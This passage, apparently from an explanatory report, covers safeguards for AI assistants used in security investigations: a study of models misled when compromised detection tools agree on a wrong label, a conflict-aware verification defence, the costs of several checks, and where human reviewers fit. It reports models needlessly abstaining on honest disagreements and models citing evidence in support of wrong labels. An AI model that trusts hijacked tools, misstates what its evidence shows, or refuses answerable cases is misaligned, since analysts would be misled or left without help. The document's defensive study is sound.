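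*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) studied conflicting evidence in more detail, though with detection tools instead of written reports. Four tools each labelled a network connection as harmless or as some kind of attack. Zhang made up to three of them give the same wrong label and asked small open models to reach a verdict. The models were 50% to 72% accurate with one tool wrong, but at most 8% accurate with three wrong, or 13% when they reasoned step by step.

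The defence, conflict-aware verification, starts with an equal vote among the tools. The vote ignores their stated confidence because a faulty or hijacked tool can report any confidence level. A separate check then compares the connection's raw data with known examples of each kind of traffic. If the tools are divided, or the check contradicts the vote, a language model or a fixed rule weighs the leading candidates using the check's result.

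When three of the four tools were wrong, the version with a language model was right 84% to 88% of the time, and the fixed rule was right 80% to 83% of the time. The fixed rule made no errors when one or two tools were wrong. These results are weaker than they look, because the separate check alone was right about every connection in this experiment, so a system that used only that check and ignored all four tools would have scored 100%.

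Zhang then made the check unreliable by mislabelling 5% to 30% of its examples. The defence still helped when two or three tools were wrong. When at most one was wrong, the defence repeated the check's mistakes, and counting the check as a fifth vote worked better. A team using the defence therefore relies on the check instead of the tools, and has to measure how reliable the check is.

Models also misread the check. In an earlier version of the defence, they adopted the wrong label 307 times even though the check pointed to the right one. In 88% of these cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule can't misread the check's number in this way, and giving the models a plain result such as "supports Benign" helped them.

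Disagreement between unaltered tools also caused problems. One model without the defence abstained on 63% of 300 connections where these tools disagreed, although a simple weighted vote was right at least 99% of the time.

Written reports have no equivalent of the raw network data, and reports that agree may all be repeating one source. Harrow Freight's own logs or a notice from the software's maker would be better independent evidence.

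### What the checks cost

The figures below come from different tests with different models, so they show the price of each check but can't rank them.

| Check | Effect on errors | Good answers lost | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | Ranked sufficient text higher in 84% of pairs | Depends on the cut-off | 0.04 seconds on one graphics processor |
| Guaranteed quotation | Almost no fabricated quotations, but no fewer false answers overall | At most 4% of answerable questions, about as many as without it | 4.2–4.4 seconds with five passages, against 0.8–0.9 |
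| CTI2TTP | Verification raised the share of listed techniques that were right from 56% to 82% | 24 right techniques rejected | 92 seconds and 23 cents per report, against 6 seconds and 1 cent for a single prompt |
| Twin Worlds, with GPT-5.1 | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 5% to 70% | Under 1% abstention on mostly answerable questions | Four model calls and 3.8 seconds, against one call and 1.6 seconds |
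| Conflict-aware verification | With three of four tools wrong, accuracy rose from at most 8% to 84–88% | One model abstained on 85 of 300 honest disagreements | 3.4 seconds per model call on a laptop, but calls on only 0.7% of clean traffic |

A second search usually adds a few seconds. The consensus gate tested on radiology reports is another option, though a costlier one.

Combining checks helps only if they catch different errors. Suppose two checks each stop 70 of 100 false answers. If their misses are unrelated, about 9 false answers get through both. If both miss the same 30, the second check only adds delay and rejects more correct answers. The CVE number from the third passage could get past the quotation check, Twin Worlds and a weak verifier, because all three might accept the same wrong link.

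Most teams can sensibly start with a sufficiency test, one targeted second search and a software check that every quotation is genuine. These use few enough resources to run on every question. Twin Worlds is best suited to questions about well-known attackers, and claim verification is best suited to answers that will go into a ticket or a patch request.

### Where people should review

A human reviewer is most useful for deciding whether a genuine quote describes the attack the user asked about, because automatic checks are weakest at this. The reviewer needs to see the question, the quoted sentence with the text around it, and the report's name and date.

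The reviewer should read these before the assistant's draft. In a pilot test, Zhang found that models shown a combined probability followed the wrong majority almost every time, apparently because that probability looked like independent evidence. People may make the same mistake with a confident draft.

An analyst should review the assistant's answer before the team takes any step that is hard to undo, such as closing an investigation or publicly naming an attacker, and before it blocks an address based on one report. An analyst should also review the answer whenever reports conflict. Ceraku's system sends a case to an analyst if it detects a contradiction or if the overall trust score is too low, but an invented CVE number would count as purely informational and go unreviewed. A team that adopts these rules should therefore also require approval before adding the assistant's answers to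 any collection the assistant searches.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers that passed every check, since the flagged cases don't show which false answers the checks miss.
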